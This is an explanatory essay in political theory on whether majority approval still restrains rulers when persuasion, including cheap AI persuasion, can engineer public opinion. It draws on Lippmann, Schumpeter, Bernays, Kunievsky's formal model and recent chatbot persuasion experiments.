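# Whether majority approval still constrains rulers when public opinion can be engineered

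## How approval limits rulers, and what it means to manufacture it

Majority approval is one of the main limits on what a democratic government can do. Before a ruler, whether a president, a governing party or a school board, can carry out a policy, enough voters or their elected representatives have to accept it in an election, a parliament or a referendum. This limit works only if the public's opinion comes from somewhere other than the ruler. Since at least the First World War, when governments ran propaganda on a national scale, writers on politics have doubted that it does, and cheap, persuasive AI has revived the doubt.

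The support share, p, is the fraction of the public that backs a given policy. The approval threshold, q, is the support share a proposal needs to pass, which is one half under simple majority. A ruler whose proposal falls short, with p below q, can drop it, amend it until enough people like it, or try to change public opinion. Theories of democratic restraint mostly assume that rulers drop or amend. The worry about engineered opinion is that changing public opinion becomes the easiest option.

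### What the prospect of refusal does

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out the mechanism for referendums on local spending. An official, called the agenda setter, wants the largest budget possible and proposes a single figure to the voters. Each voter has an ideal budget and likes others less the further they are from it. If at least half vote yes, the proposed figure becomes the budget; otherwise, spending goes to a fallback level that the law fixes in advance.

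Suppose the median voter wants to spend $100 a head, the fallback if voters reject the proposal is $60, and voters mind overspending as much as underspending. The median voter finds $140 no worse than $60, so half the voters will accept $140, and the setter proposes it. With a fallback of $90, the most the setter can get is $110. With a fallback of $100 or more, no increase can pass. Approval limits the setter, but how tightly depends on the fallback.

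Romer and Rosenthal even found that a large majority may be better off when the setter can levy some tax without voter approval. If voters must approve every dollar, rejecting the budget means having no schools, which gives the setter a strong threat. Oregon's school boards worked under a milder version of this rule. They had to ask voters each year for anything above a statutory amount. That amount grew by 6 percent a year from a base related to the district's spending in 1916, so it varied widely between districts.

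The setter in this model never loses a vote, because the setter knows what voters will refuse and does not propose it. A long run of easy victories is therefore poor evidence that a ruler is unconstrained. The approval threshold also affects what the setter proposes, even if no proposal is ever defeated. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014) looks at one person making a take-it-or-leave-it offer to a large group that votes on it. It shows that under many circumstances a unanimity rule leaves the voters better off, because the proposer has to make a more attractive offer.

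Romer and Rosenthal take each voter's ideal budget as given. But if the setter in the example can persuade the median voter to want $120 instead of $100, the budget that passes against a $60 fallback rises from $140 to $180. Each dollar added to the median voter's ideal raises the budget that passes by two dollars.

### Constraint and legitimacy

People also value approval because they think it gives a government the right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. In the descriptive sense, which comes from the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when its people have a certain faith in it. In the normative sense, it is legitimate when its power or authority is actually justified. John Locke thought this justification depended on individual consent, though even consent could not justify a government that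 suspended natural law.

Constraint is a simpler, causal matter of what the public would have stopped the ruler from doing. Consent and constraint can each exist without the other. A beloved leader who could win a vote on anything may have everyone's consent and face no constraint. A public that blocks a sensible treaty because of a false rumour still constrains its government.

Manufactured approval affects legitimacy differently under different theories. In Weber's sense, successful propaganda makes a regime more legitimate, because the faith it produces still counts as faith. A follower of Locke has grounds to object, since Locke cared whether authority passed to the state in the right way. The political theorist David Beetham, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, held that power over people is legitimate when "it can be justified in terms of their beliefs". That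 is less reassuring if the ruler supplies the beliefs. Whichever theory is right, needing a majority does not constrain a ruler who can get one for either of two opposite policies.

### Lippmann, Schumpeter and Bernays

The modern form of the worry dates from the First World War. The Bulwark's *Public Opinion at 100* describes how government and press, above all in Britain, worked together to build support for the war with invented stories, such as the "corpse factories" where the Germans supposedly boiled down their own dead. The American journalist Walter Lippmann wrote propaganda leaflets as an army captain in France. In *Public Opinion*, Lippmann (1922) called the creation of consent a very old art that democracy was supposed to have ended. He argued that it had improved instead, because its practitioners now relied on psychological research rather than rule of thumb. As a result, he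 wrote, "the old constants of our thinking have become variables."

A century later, *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) makes almost the same point in economic terms. It argues that as AI lowers the cost of persuasion, public preferences stop being a fixed constraint on elites and become closer to a "choice variable".

Lippmann did not think leaders could get consent for just anything. Experience eventually corrects some opinions, though unevenly. Leaders have a free hand where the results of a policy are distant, hidden or postponed, which is why he thought governments could do largely as they liked in foreign affairs. In local affairs, people can see the results. A nation may come to believe that higher freight rates will make the railways prosperous, but they will not prosper if the rates push prices beyond what customers will pay.

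The economist Joseph Schumpeter, whose theory of democracy does not start from the popular will, went further. He argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that the will found in politics is mostly "not a genuine but a manufactured will", produced by the political process rather than driving it.

Edward Bernays, a founder of the public relations profession, made his living by engineering public approval. His 1947 essay *The Engineering of Consent* describes how to survey the public, find the motives that move it, choose themes that appeal to those motives, and create events that newspapers will report. Bernays reasoned that everyone who wants to get anything done depends on public approval, so everyone has to engineer it, and he called doing so "the very essence of the democratic process". He admitted that demagogues could use the same methods just as successfully. He thought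 that only those who deserve good will can keep it in the long run, but that others can keep it long enough to do a lot of damage.

Lippmann denounced publicity agents as propagandists and censors, but later writers often treat him and Bernays as partners, with Lippmann supplying the theory and Bernays the practice. Jansen (2013), in *Semantic Tyranny*, traces that story to Bernays himself and shows how critics of public relations such as Stuart Ewen adopted it. She is right about Lippmann's view of publicity agents, although her phrase "vehement critic" makes him sound like more of a purist than he was. In *Public Opinion*, he also concedes that in an emergency, manipulating the masses through symbols may be the only quick way to do something critical.

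### Three ways to manufacture consent

Manufactured consent is support that exists only because the party seeking approval produced it. A ruler can produce it by changing what people believe, changing what they want, or faking the signs that they agree.

Wartime casualty lists show how governments can change beliefs. Lippmann reports that France never published its lists, while Britain, America and Germany spread the losses of a big battle over long periods, so nobody at home could take in the total at once. Families who would have turned against an offensive had they known how many casualties it caused went on supporting it. The governments that released the figures slowly did not need to falsify them. Schumpeter described selective information of this kind as "an attempt to lie by speaking the truth". Outright forgery is another way to change beliefs. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election,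 a fabricated recording circulated in which a liberal candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, says only that the recording may have swayed a very close contest.

Changing preferences leaves the facts about a policy alone and alters how much people care about them, or what the policy stands for. Lippmann's example is a transit fare. In the heat of a campaign an eight-cent fare becomes un-American, something the revolutionary fathers died to prevent. A voter who now hates the fare has learned nothing about what the trains cost to run. Schools can do similar work over a generation, and Kunievsky lists schooling among the ways in which governments form preferences directly. The usual term for the result is endogenous preferences: preferences that are partly the product of the institutions or actors they are supposed to judge. (Kunievsky also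 lists rewards for compliance, which can buy a vote without changing anyone's mind.)

Rulers who fake the signs of support need to change only how much support other people think they have. In 2025 Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary ran a consultation, Voks 2025, on whether Ukraine should join the European Union. The government organised and completed it within weeks. The result was not binding, but it lent popular backing to Hungary's veto position in Brussels. Altman treats the consultation as the manufacture of a national mandate and notes criticism of its weak safeguards. Many Hungarians may well have opposed accession anyway, but a poorly guarded consultation run by the side that wants a particular answer is weak evidence of whether they did.

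Faking approval works in fewer situations than the other methods, because an honestly counted secret ballot defeats it. It works where someone has to judge public opinion from petitions, crowds, polls or posts. But faked support can also create real support. Altman describes campaigns that could fabricate thousands of social media profiles to simulate a mass movement, which real people then join because they think it is real.

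### Why persuasion is not manufacture by itself

Manufactured consent differs from ordinary persuasion, although its definition, taken literally, might seem to cover both, since a minister who wins an argument also creates support that did not exist before. In ordinary persuasion, the minister's part is replaceable. If the case for a new hospital rests on sound evidence, people could have heard it from a doctor or a newspaper, along with the opposition's reply, and still have been persuaded. Manufactured support depends on who controls the presentation, and would disappear if people heard the same facts in full from someone with no stake in the answer.

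Schumpeter conceded in a footnote that genuine wishes cannot always be separated from manufactured ones, since even genuine wishes result from past influences, including propaganda. The political theorist Lisa Disch thinks it is a mistake to look for wishes that politics has not influenced. In *Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox*, Disch (2012) argues that representatives help create the interests they claim only to stand for, so there is no public that formed its views without leaders to use as a standard. In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, Disch (2011) proposes "reflexivity" as the measure of legitimate mobilisation, meaning roughly whether the political system as a whole keeps inviting people to object to what others claim on their behalf.

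*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) raises a related problem for AI systems that would take their ethics from society's combined values. Anyone could steer such a system by changing people's values, but education changes values too, and few would want to ban it. Designers therefore need a standard for telling good influence from bad. They cannot get it by asking society, because the standard helps determine what society's values turn out to be. Majority approval faces the same circularity, because a vote cannot show that the opinions behind it formed in an acceptable way.

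We can partly judge whether approval constrains a ruler without settling whether the public's opinions are genuine. The test is whether the ruler could have won the same approval for the opposite policy. A minister who persuades with good evidence could not have, because the evidence supports only one of the two policies. If the ruler could have won approval for either, the need for approval did not limit the choice.

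### Two families of model

Formal models of persuasion differ in what the ruler can change. In one group, voters have fixed preferences and the ruler designs the information they receive. The best-known version is Bayesian persuasion, which the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow set out in 2011. In it, voters know how the ruler designed the information and update their beliefs rationally.

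Suppose voters will back a policy only if they think it at least 50 percent likely to work, and they initially put the chance at 30 percent. The ruler sets up an inquiry, announces its methods and must publish its verdict. A perfectly accurate inquiry would clear the policy 30 percent of the time. The ruler instead designs a lenient one, which always clears a policy that would work and has a 3/7 chance of clearing one that would not. It clears the policy with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Voters know about the leniency, so when the inquiry clears the policy, they put its chance of working at 0.3/0.6, or 50 percent, and approve. The ruler has raised the chance of approval from 30 to 60 percent without deceiving anyone.

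The ruler can go no further, though, because a more lenient inquiry would clear the policy so often that a favourable verdict would no longer persuade anyone. Voters' scepticism limits the ruler in this way as long as they reason correctly and their preferences stay the same. Other models in this family concern what voters can learn from third parties. Lupia (1992) studied when referendums serve the majority and when they serve an organised minority that controls the agenda. In that model, voters are unsure what the agenda setter wants but may have credible endorsements to guide them.

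In the other family of models, the preferences themselves change. Kunievsky's model lets an elite shift the support share directly from p to a new value by paying a persuasion cost, the amount a ruler must spend to produce a shift of a given size. This cost rises more than proportionally with the size of the shift, so converting a few people is much easier than converting a whole society. Kunievsky leaves open how the elite persuades people, and information is one of the permitted channels. But the cost does not depend on whether the policy is any good, and no voter in the model discounts a message because of who sent it, so the cost is the only limit on persuasion. Much of the disagreement over whether approval still limits rulers is about which family better describes how people form political opinions.

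### Four protective devices

Constitutional designers have long distrusted simple majorities, and four of their remedies come up repeatedly in this debate.

A supermajority rule sets the approval threshold above one half, such as two thirds. It was meant to prevent faction, in which a bare majority votes to benefit itself at everyone else's expense. A cooling-off period is a required wait between proposing a decision and making it final, often with a second vote. It guards against passion that would fade with time. Sortition means choosing decision-makers by lot, which kept factions and rich families from capturing offices they could have won or bought in an election. A minipublic is a randomly selected group of citizens who hear evidence and deliberate before giving a judgment. It is a remedy for the quick answers people give before they have any reason to think.

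Lippmann also read the checks and balances of the American Constitution as the framers' remedy for the problem of public opinion. James Madison and Alexander Hamilton feared local and class interests and set them against one another. But in Lippmann's account the founders "did not understand how to manipulate a large electorate", so they had little reason to guard against a government that did. A supermajority rule requires a ruler to find more supporters, and a cooling-off period requires the ruler to keep them for longer. For a ruler who can manufacture support, both may only mean more effort, and the case for either device depends on how much more.

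## The view that cheap persuasion makes public opinion the ruler's choice

Kunievsky models what happens as persuasion gets cheaper. In the model, the need for approval restrains a ruler only when public opinion starts too far from the approval threshold to be worth moving. Cheaper persuasion makes it worthwhile to move opinion from farther away. If persuasion becomes cheap enough, opinion is worth moving from any starting point, and the ruler in effect chooses what the public thinks.

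### How far a ruler can move opinion

In Kunievsky's model, there are two possible policies, 0 and 1. Each period begins with a random "state of the world", which determines which policy the ruler wants. The state is 1 with probability π, regardless of the previous period's state. For example, a government might want to admit more foreign workers one year and fewer the next because the economy has changed. Kunievsky leaves the ruler's motive open, so the ruler could be a public-spirited government responding to events or a clique looking after its own members.

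Here p is the share of the public that supports policy 1. Policy 1 goes through if p is above one half, policy 0 goes through if p is below one half, and the ruler chooses if p is exactly one half. The ruler gains a benefit H if the policy it wants goes through, and nothing otherwise. Before the policy is settled, the ruler can move p to a new value p′ at a persuasion cost of c(p′ − p), which is the same in both directions and rises ever more steeply with the size of the shift. Each period begins with the support share from the end of the previous one.

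In the single-period case, the ruler spends nothing if a majority already backs the policy the ruler wants. Otherwise, the ruler raises support to exactly one half, provided this costs no more than H, since going further costs more and gains nothing. The largest shift worth making, the ruler's reach, therefore solves c(reach) = H.

Suppose the cost is k times the square of the shift, so that k measures how expensive persuasion is. Then k × reach² = H, and the reach is √(H/k). With H = 1, the reach grows like this as k falls:

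| k | Cost of a 10-point shift | Reach | Lowest support from which the ruler can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 18% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0% |

At k = 4, a ruler facing a public unanimously opposed to the policy would only break even by converting half of it. Below 4, the ruler comes out ahead whatever the policy's initial level of support.

The reach can be used to tell whether a ruler could have won the same approval for the opposite policy. If the support share p is within the ruler's reach of one half, the ruler can profitably get a majority for either policy, so the need for a majority does not decide which one goes through. At k = 100, this is true for any support share between 40 and 60 percent. Persuasion still takes resources in that range, so the need for approval burdens the ruler without blocking either policy. The formula also implies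 that approval restrains rulers least on the policies they want most, because reach grows with the ruler's gain. A ruler who would gain only 0.25 from a minor policy has a reach of five points instead of ten, and gives up sooner.

The formula also implies that reach grows more slowly than costs fall. When k drops by 90 percent, from 100 to 10, reach only roughly triples. This follows from the assumption that cost rises with the square of the shift. If cost were proportional to the shift, the same drop would multiply reach by ten. Kunievsky does not estimate the cost for any real government, so the model shows how the limit could fail but not how close any government is to that point.

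### Why a lone ruler wants a divided public

A ruler who expects to stay in power has a reason to move opinion even when the public already agrees with him. He may want the opposite policy next year, and winning a majority for it will take little persuasion only if the public is close to evenly split.

A ruler with a comfortable majority behind its own policy can gain by spending money to shrink that majority. Suppose the ruler weighs two periods equally, either state is equally likely, and k = 100 again. The ruler wants policy 1, and 59 percent of the public backs it. Doing nothing costs nothing now, but there is an even chance that the ruler will want policy 0 next time. Moving opinion nine points would then cost 0.81, so the expected cost is about 0.41. If the ruler instead pays 0.09 now to lower support to 56 percent, the expected cost of a later reversal falls to 0.18, for a total of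 0.27.

Kunievsky proves a general version of this and calls it the "polarization pull". A single ruler either leaves opinion where it is or moves it towards an even split, even when the model has infinitely many periods. Once the public is evenly split, the ruler keeps it that way and gets its preferred policy in every period without spending anything on persuasion. Polarisation here means only closeness to an even split, so a country divided equally over a tariff counts as maximally polarised even if the disagreement is mild.

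Rulers will also move opinion further if they expect it to be useful later. In the two-period example, a ruler facing a hostile majority will spend up to 1.5, instead of 1, to bring opinion to one half, because an evenly split public will be useful in the next period as well. The ruler will therefore move opinion by up to about 12 points, instead of 10. The pull toward an even split is stronger when rulers are more patient or the stakes are higher.

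If this is right, close votes are poor evidence that a government is constrained. In the one-ruler model, the public restrains rulers least in a country whose referendums all end 51 to 49, even though rulers there seem to have to fight for every vote. Romer and Rosenthal's agenda-setter model showed that easy victories are also poor evidence that a ruler is unconstrained.

Kunievsky also argues that cheaper persuasion speeds up the move towards an even split. The conclusion seems right, but the proof is weaker than it looks because it compares an expensive technology with a cheap one while holding fixed the future value to the ruler of each level of support. Cheap persuasion changes that value because it also makes later reversals cheaper, which gives the ruler less reason to move opinion towards an even split now. In the example above, the two effects cancel exactly. Halving k halves both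 today's cost and tomorrow's, so the ruler still moves opinion from 59 to 56 percent.

Cheaper persuasion does change which publics the ruler tries to move. At k = 100, a ruler whose policy has 80 percent support leaves opinion alone, because overturning a majority that large would never be worth the cost. At k = 10, overturning it would be worth the cost, and the ruler starts preparing by lowering support to 70 percent. Kunievsky's long-horizon simulations show the same pattern. When persuasion is expensive, the ruler leaves most starting opinions nearly unchanged. When it is cheapest, the ruler rapidly moves the public towards an even split whenever the majority disagrees with the ruler.

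AI might also help rulers predict what they will want. Kunievsky represents this as a rise in π, which makes one state much more likely than the other. When π = 0.9 in the two-period example, a ruler in the usual state whose policy has 59 percent support has little reason to prepare for a change and lowers that majority by less than one point. In the rare state, the ruler expects to want the usual policy again soon, so if 59 percent of the public backs the unusual policy, the ruler moves opinion more than four points towards an even split. Opinion should therefore stay fairly stable in ordinary times and become more divided in exceptional ones.

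Raising π makes the world steadier, though, which is different from improving the ruler's forecasts. A ruler who could see one period ahead in an equally changeable world would stop insuring against reversals that were not coming, and would start early on those that were, spreading the cost over two periods. Better forecasts could therefore mean less meddling with opinion in some years and more in others.

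### When two rulers take turns

Kunievsky then adds a second elite, which wants the opposite policy from the first in every state. Elite A governs in odd periods and elite B in even ones, and both face the same cost of moving opinion when in power. If the public is evenly split, A can still steer it at little cost, but so can B once it takes power.

In the two-period version, B moves last, so it has no later period to consider. It overturns any majority it dislikes if opinion is close enough to one half to make this worthwhile. If A leaves opinion within that range, B gets its way in the second period and A gets nothing. At the edges of the range, overturning the majority would cost B as much as it would gain, and Kunievsky assumes that B then leaves it alone. These edges are the "semi-lock" positions, which are at 40 and 60 percent when k = 100.

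Suppose A wants policy 1, 55 percent of the public backs it, both periods count equally, and both states are equally likely. A lone ruler would let this majority shrink to about 53 percent. If B is about to take over, A does better by raising support to the semi-lock at 60 percent. This costs 0.25 and gives A an even chance of a second benefit of 1, an expected gain of 0.5. If support started at 52 percent, reaching 60 would cost 0.64, so A would leave opinion alone. From an even split, reaching a semi-lock always costs H, which is more than A can expect to gain. Building a semi-lock is therefore worthwhile only when opinion is already partway there.

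The lock is partial because it protects a particular policy, and which policy each elite wants depends on the state of the world. If that state changes in the second period, B wants policy 1, so A's spending has helped its rival.

Rivalry between A and B does restore a kind of limit. If B comes to power and 60 percent of the public opposes what it wants, B has to accept the majority's policy. A manufactured part of that majority to constrain B, and the constraint holds whether or not the public's consent is genuine.

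As persuasion gets cheaper, a ruler needs a larger majority to create a semi-lock, because support has to be at the edge of the rival's reach. At k = 10, A would have to raise support to 82 percent to deter B. At k = 4 it would need unanimity, and below that semi-locks disappear because even unanimity would not be enough. A is then better off keeping the public evenly split, so that it can at least get its own way cheaply when it next holds power.

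For longer horizons, Kunievsky simulates the model at particular parameter values instead of proving a result. When persuasion is expensive, neither elite tries to shift opinion across wide ranges of its possible values. When it is cheap, opinion converges on an even split. At intermediate costs, the elites may push the public towards agreement or division, depending on where opinion starts and how predictable the future is.

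When persuasion is cheap, the main limit on each elite is how long it holds power. Policy can reverse every time power changes hands, with a majority approving each reversal.

### Earlier work on preferences that politics shapes

Political scientists and economists questioned the assumption of fixed preferences long before AI could persuade anyone. But they mostly studied cases where institutions shape preferences without anyone choosing the result.

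Gerber and Jackson (1993), in *Endogenous Preferences and the Study of Institutions*, treated voters' policy views as dependent on the electoral process. They studied civil rights between 1956 and 1964 and the Vietnam War between 1968 and 1972. On both issues, the relationship between people's party and their opinion changed at about the time the major parties changed their positions. A similar pattern would appear if some voters had kept their opinions and switched parties, so the pattern alone does not show that opinions followed the parties. If they did, election results partly reflect views that supporters learned from their parties.

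Gerber and Jackson's model of how preferences adapt is Bayesian, so it belongs to both families of persuasion model. A voter who treats a party's new position as evidence about which policy to want is updating a belief and changing a preference at once. The parties could have changed position for other reasons and led their supporters to follow without intending to change anyone's mind.

Bowles (1998) argues in *Endogenous Preferences* that values and tastes depend on economic institutions. Markets, firms and bureaucracies affect how people frame a choice and whether they do something for its own sake or for a reward. They also influence which norms survive, what tasks people do all day, and how children learn from adults. Bowles compares acquiring a preference to acquiring an accent, which people can do on purpose but usually don't. A policy that changes an institution may therefore change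 the standards people later judge it by, even if nobody intended that.

Bowles accepts that deliberate persuasion, such as indoctrination and advertising, is important, but finds that other influences look at least as powerful where studies exist. When people changed their brand of food or soap, for example, personal contact mattered considerably more than advertising. This is a reason to doubt that a ruler can move opinion cheaply by broadcasting. The implications for chatbots are less clear, because they can hold a separate conversation with each voter but are not the voter's friends or workmates.

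Bowles's account of cultural change raises a harder problem for Kunievsky. In Bowles's model, people copy traits that bring success and also traits that are common. The population can settle where these two pressures balance, and it drifts back if pushed away from a stable balance. In Kunievsky's model, opinion stays wherever a ruler puts it. If it drifted back instead, a ruler would have to keep spending to hold the public near an even split, and a precautionary campaign might wear off before the ruler needed it. The ruler could still move opinion as far within a single period, but would lose much of the reason to divide the public in advance.

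Conformity can also work in a ruler's favour. If people copy whatever is common, opinion may keep moving by itself once it passes a tipping point, so that later converts cost less than earlier ones. That contradicts Kunievsky's assumption that each further point of support costs more than the last. A ruler might then find that small shifts in opinion are useless but that a large one costs less than expected.

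*Democratic Values and Institutions* (Besley and Persson 2019) treats the share of citizens who will defend democracy itself as endogenous. In each period of the model, the group in power chooses between democracy and autocracy, unbound by earlier promises. Material gain alone would never be enough to make most citizens protest. "Concerned" citizens also care about democracy for society as a whole, and they will protest against autocracy when the personal burden is low enough. The more of them there are, the more likely a protest is to succeed and the less attractive autocracy becomes to the group in power.

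The share of concerned citizens grows under democracy, where they are glad to have their rights and others come to share their values. It shrinks under autocracy, where they live with a constant sense of injustice. As a result, a country that starts with a share above a tipping point ends up as a permanent democracy, while one that starts below it ends up in what Besley and Persson call an "autocracy trap". Along the way, a country can switch between democracy and autocracy for a long time, as most of the 50 countries that they follow from 1875 did.

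Some survey evidence fits this account. Besley and Persson compared people within the same former colonies and found that those who had turned 16 by independence were less likely to value democracy strongly than those who grew up later. The gap was about a tenth of the worldwide average, and they found a similar gap in countries that had been under Soviet control. They present these results as correlations. The comparison adjusts for year of birth, but the two generations differed in more than the regime they grew up under.

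Kunievsky takes majority rule as given and lets rulers influence what people think about policies. In Besley and Persson's model, the incumbent respects democracy only as long as enough people would fight for it. Democratic values in their model decline as a by-product of autocracy, without anyone setting out to weaken them. But a ruler who could also engineer opinion about democracy itself would need to do so only until the share of citizens willing to fight for it fell below the tipping point, after which it would keep falling without further persuasion.

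### Which results depend on the assumptions

Kunievsky allows only two policies, which makes winning approval all or nothing, but many real decisions are about amounts. In Romer and Rosenthal's referendums, for instance, an official can pass a larger budget by persuading the median voter to want a little more. If the cost of persuasion grows with the square of the shift in opinion, persuading that voter to want the first few extra dollars costs almost nothing, so the official gains from at least a little persuasion whatever voters think at the start. The limit that majority approval places on the official then loosens gradually as costs fall, rather than suddenly at a particular value of k.

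An even split also has no clear meaning when voters have many different ideal budgets. A ruler might still want opinion to be where future changes are easy, but this would mean keeping the median voter's ideal near the middle of the budgets the ruler might later want. The general claim that cheaper persuasion weakens the limit still holds with many options, but the 50 percent target and the semi-locks on either side of it do not carry over as easily.

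Even with two policies, aiming for exactly half the public's support makes sense only if the ruler can control opinion precisely and wins ties. If late news or uneven turnout could shift the result by a couple of points, a ruler who left the public evenly split would lose about half the time. A cautious ruler would aim slightly higher, so slim majorities are a more believable prediction than an even split. If the law required two thirds instead of one half, the ruler would have to aim for a different level of support.

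More seriously, the model leaves out the possibility of losing an election. The lone ruler governs forever, and the two elites alternate in power on schedule, whatever the public thinks of them. Voters approve policies but never choose who governs. Real governments have to win support for their policies and also stay in office, and a minister may persuade the public to support a policy but lose office because of the campaign used to persuade them.

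In *Ideology for the Future*, Izzo studies parties that have to win elections and can also change what voters want. Voters in the model are unsure which policy suits them. They learn by living under the winner's policy, and they learn more when that policy is more radical. A party with unpopular views may have to choose between winning the next election and changing voters' preferences so that it can win on a better platform later, so it can have a strategic reason to lose. Kunievsky's elites never face that choice, because their popularity doesn't affect when they govern.

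The semi-lock result depends heavily on the fixed schedule, since A builds the lock knowing that B will govern next. If a large majority for A's policy also helped keep A in office, A would have a second reason to build that majority, and B might never govern. A lone ruler facing elections would also hesitate to shrink a popular policy's majority if voters judged the government by that policy. The most robust result is the reach for a single decision, because a ruler can calculate it without knowing who governs next.

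In the model, whoever is out of power can't spend money on opinion, which is why an even split suits a lone ruler so well. If an opposition could spend too, it could tip an evenly divided public as cheaply as the ruler could. The ruler would then want a buffer, for much the same reason that A wants one against B. Economists who model media competition study when rival messages cancel out, but Kunievsky's model has no rival messages within a period.

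When power changes hands, both elites face the same persuasion cost. Suppose instead that A's k is 4, perhaps because its allies own the main platforms, while B's is still 100. A can then move an evenly split public to 60 percent at a cost of 0.04, while B would have to spend 1 to reverse the shift. This move was never worthwhile under equal costs, but now it is. Semi-locks disappear only if persuasion becomes cheap for the rival. If one side gets the technology first, cheaper persuasion can make semi-locks easier to build.

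Finally, the model leaves out any backlash against persuasion. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, looked for signs of one among 1,800 people in the United States and the same number in Britain. They described a political campaign that would contact people to inform or persuade them, using either a human or a chatbot. In both countries, people trusted the organisation behind the campaign less if it wanted to persuade them, and less if it used AI. But the description openly stated the campaign's purpose and its use of a chatbot, so a ruler who concealed both could avoid this loss of trust until someone found out.

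People who distrust a persuader also seem harder to persuade. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic misconception in short conversations. Some first read a message suggesting that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Among those who saw the strongest version, persuasion was 28 percent weaker than among those who saw no message, and people argued back more. The share who completely abandoned the misconception fell from 34 to 22 percent.

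As a rough estimate, if the warning made every shift the ruler produced 28 percent smaller, the ruler's reach would also shrink by 28 percent. At k = 4, it would fall from 50 points to 36, and the ruler would again be unable to convert a public more than 86 percent opposed. Few real majorities are that large, so the warning would restore the limit only in extreme cases. At k = 100, the reach would fall from 10 points to about 7, which would matter more often because many votes are that close. However, the experiment tested a warning about the other party, and the ruler's own supporters might dismiss a similar warning about their side.

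A public that expects bias can also correct for it. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* models an AI that tilts its advice towards what each person would like to believe. Sophisticated people anticipate the tilt and filter out the predictable part, although they still learn less than they would from unbiased advice. People who underestimate the AI's incentive mistake the tilt for information. Kunievsky's cost function leaves out this difference. If more people learned to discount political messages, persuasion could get more expensive even as the technology got cheaper. Their scepticism would also make it harder for an honest government to win support with good evidence.

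A ruler who hides persuasion must wait for a chance to use it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found that eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved support for a universal basic income by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for one openly persuasive conversation. A ruler's influence therefore depends on whether people will listen, as well as on how persuasive the message is.

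Backlash would most weaken the case for dividing the public in advance. A ruler who pays to shrink a majority from 59 to 56 percent gets no benefit that year. The aim is to make it cheaper to reverse the majority later, but if people notice the campaign and trust the government less, the reversal may cost more.

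## The view that approval never expressed a popular will

Engineering public opinion causes a serious loss only if public approval used to constrain rulers. Several political theorists doubt that approval constrained them in the way most people imagine. They argue that majorities have never given governments coherent instructions, so a manufactured majority replaces nothing of much value. They think elections matter because they let people remove their rulers, and people might keep that power even if rulers can shape what they think.

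### Schumpeter's competition for votes

Schumpeter attacked what he called the classical doctrine of democracy, in which the people decide issues and elect representatives to carry out their will. He thought this will had no common good to aim at, because people disagree about ultimate values and argument cannot settle the disagreement. Even people who all want health disagree about vaccination. He also thought the typical citizen has no definite will on most national questions, and puts less disciplined effort into a political problem than into a game of bridge. A bridge player suffers the consequences of mistakes at once. Consumers learn similarly from experience, so a pretty girl in an advertisement cannot sell a bad cigarette forever, but voters can rarely try out a policy with little loss and then drop it.

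Schumpeter also doubted that voting gives people what they want, even when they want something definite. As First Consul, Napoleon settled the conflict between the French state and the Catholic Church on terms that proved very popular. Schumpeter argued that a democratic process would probably have ended in deadlock, because neither the anticlericals nor the Catholics could have offered those terms, although both could accept them once Napoleon imposed them.

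Schumpeter therefore defined democracy as a method in which leaders win the power to decide through "a competitive struggle for the people's vote". Voters produce a government and can later remove it, but normally have no other control over it. Manufactured opinion is an ordinary part of this contest, as advertising is in a market. He counted even unfair competition as competition, and accepted that democracy shades gradually into autocracy, so his theory gives no clear point at which engineered opinion would make a country undemocratic.

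Ingham (2016), in *Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy*, accepts this unflattering picture of voters but rejects the conclusion. Suppose an autocrat can dismiss the head of the central bank, who therefore adopts whatever policy the autocrat wants. The autocrat controls monetary policy even before forming an opinion on it, and even if an adviser supplies that opinion. In the same way, the public controls policy if the government would enact whatever the public came to want, however vague or manipulated its opinions are.

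But if the adviser can make the autocrat want anything, the adviser is the real ruler. So Ingham says popular rule also requires that nobody have dominating control over public opinion. He expects competition between parties to prevent such control, much as competition prevents producers from setting prices as they like. If he is right, people in Schumpeter's day still had some popular rule to lose, because politicians could influence what the public wanted but could not choose it.

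### Majorities that go round in circles

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the American political scientist William Riker offered a more radical argument, which applies even if all voters have clear opinions of their own. *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (Ingham, 2013) illustrates it with a public divided over a war into three groups, any two of which make a majority.

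| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | Escalate | End the war | Continue as now |
| Doves | End the war | Continue as now | Escalate |
| Centrists | Continue as now | Escalate | End the war |

One majority prefers ending the war to continuing it as now, another prefers escalating it to ending it, and a third prefers continuing it as now to escalating it. Whatever the government does, a majority would rather it did something else. Riker called the idea that votes reveal a popular will that governments must obey "populism", and concluded that it fails "merely because it is empty".

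A government facing this public can win majority approval for escalating the war without changing anyone's mind. It first proposes ending the war, and a majority agrees. It then proposes escalating instead, and a different majority agrees, even though most people prefer the original policy to escalation. Majority approval does not constrain a ruler who can win it for any option in this way, even without propaganda.

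Riker also argued that votes cannot be interpreted because nobody can tell which results politicians or tactical voters have manipulated. The political theorist Gerry Mackie replied that being unsure about some results does not mean being unsure about all of them. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, agrees that Riker sometimes reasons this way, and compares it to mishearing one of his wife's remarks and concluding that he can never know what she has said.

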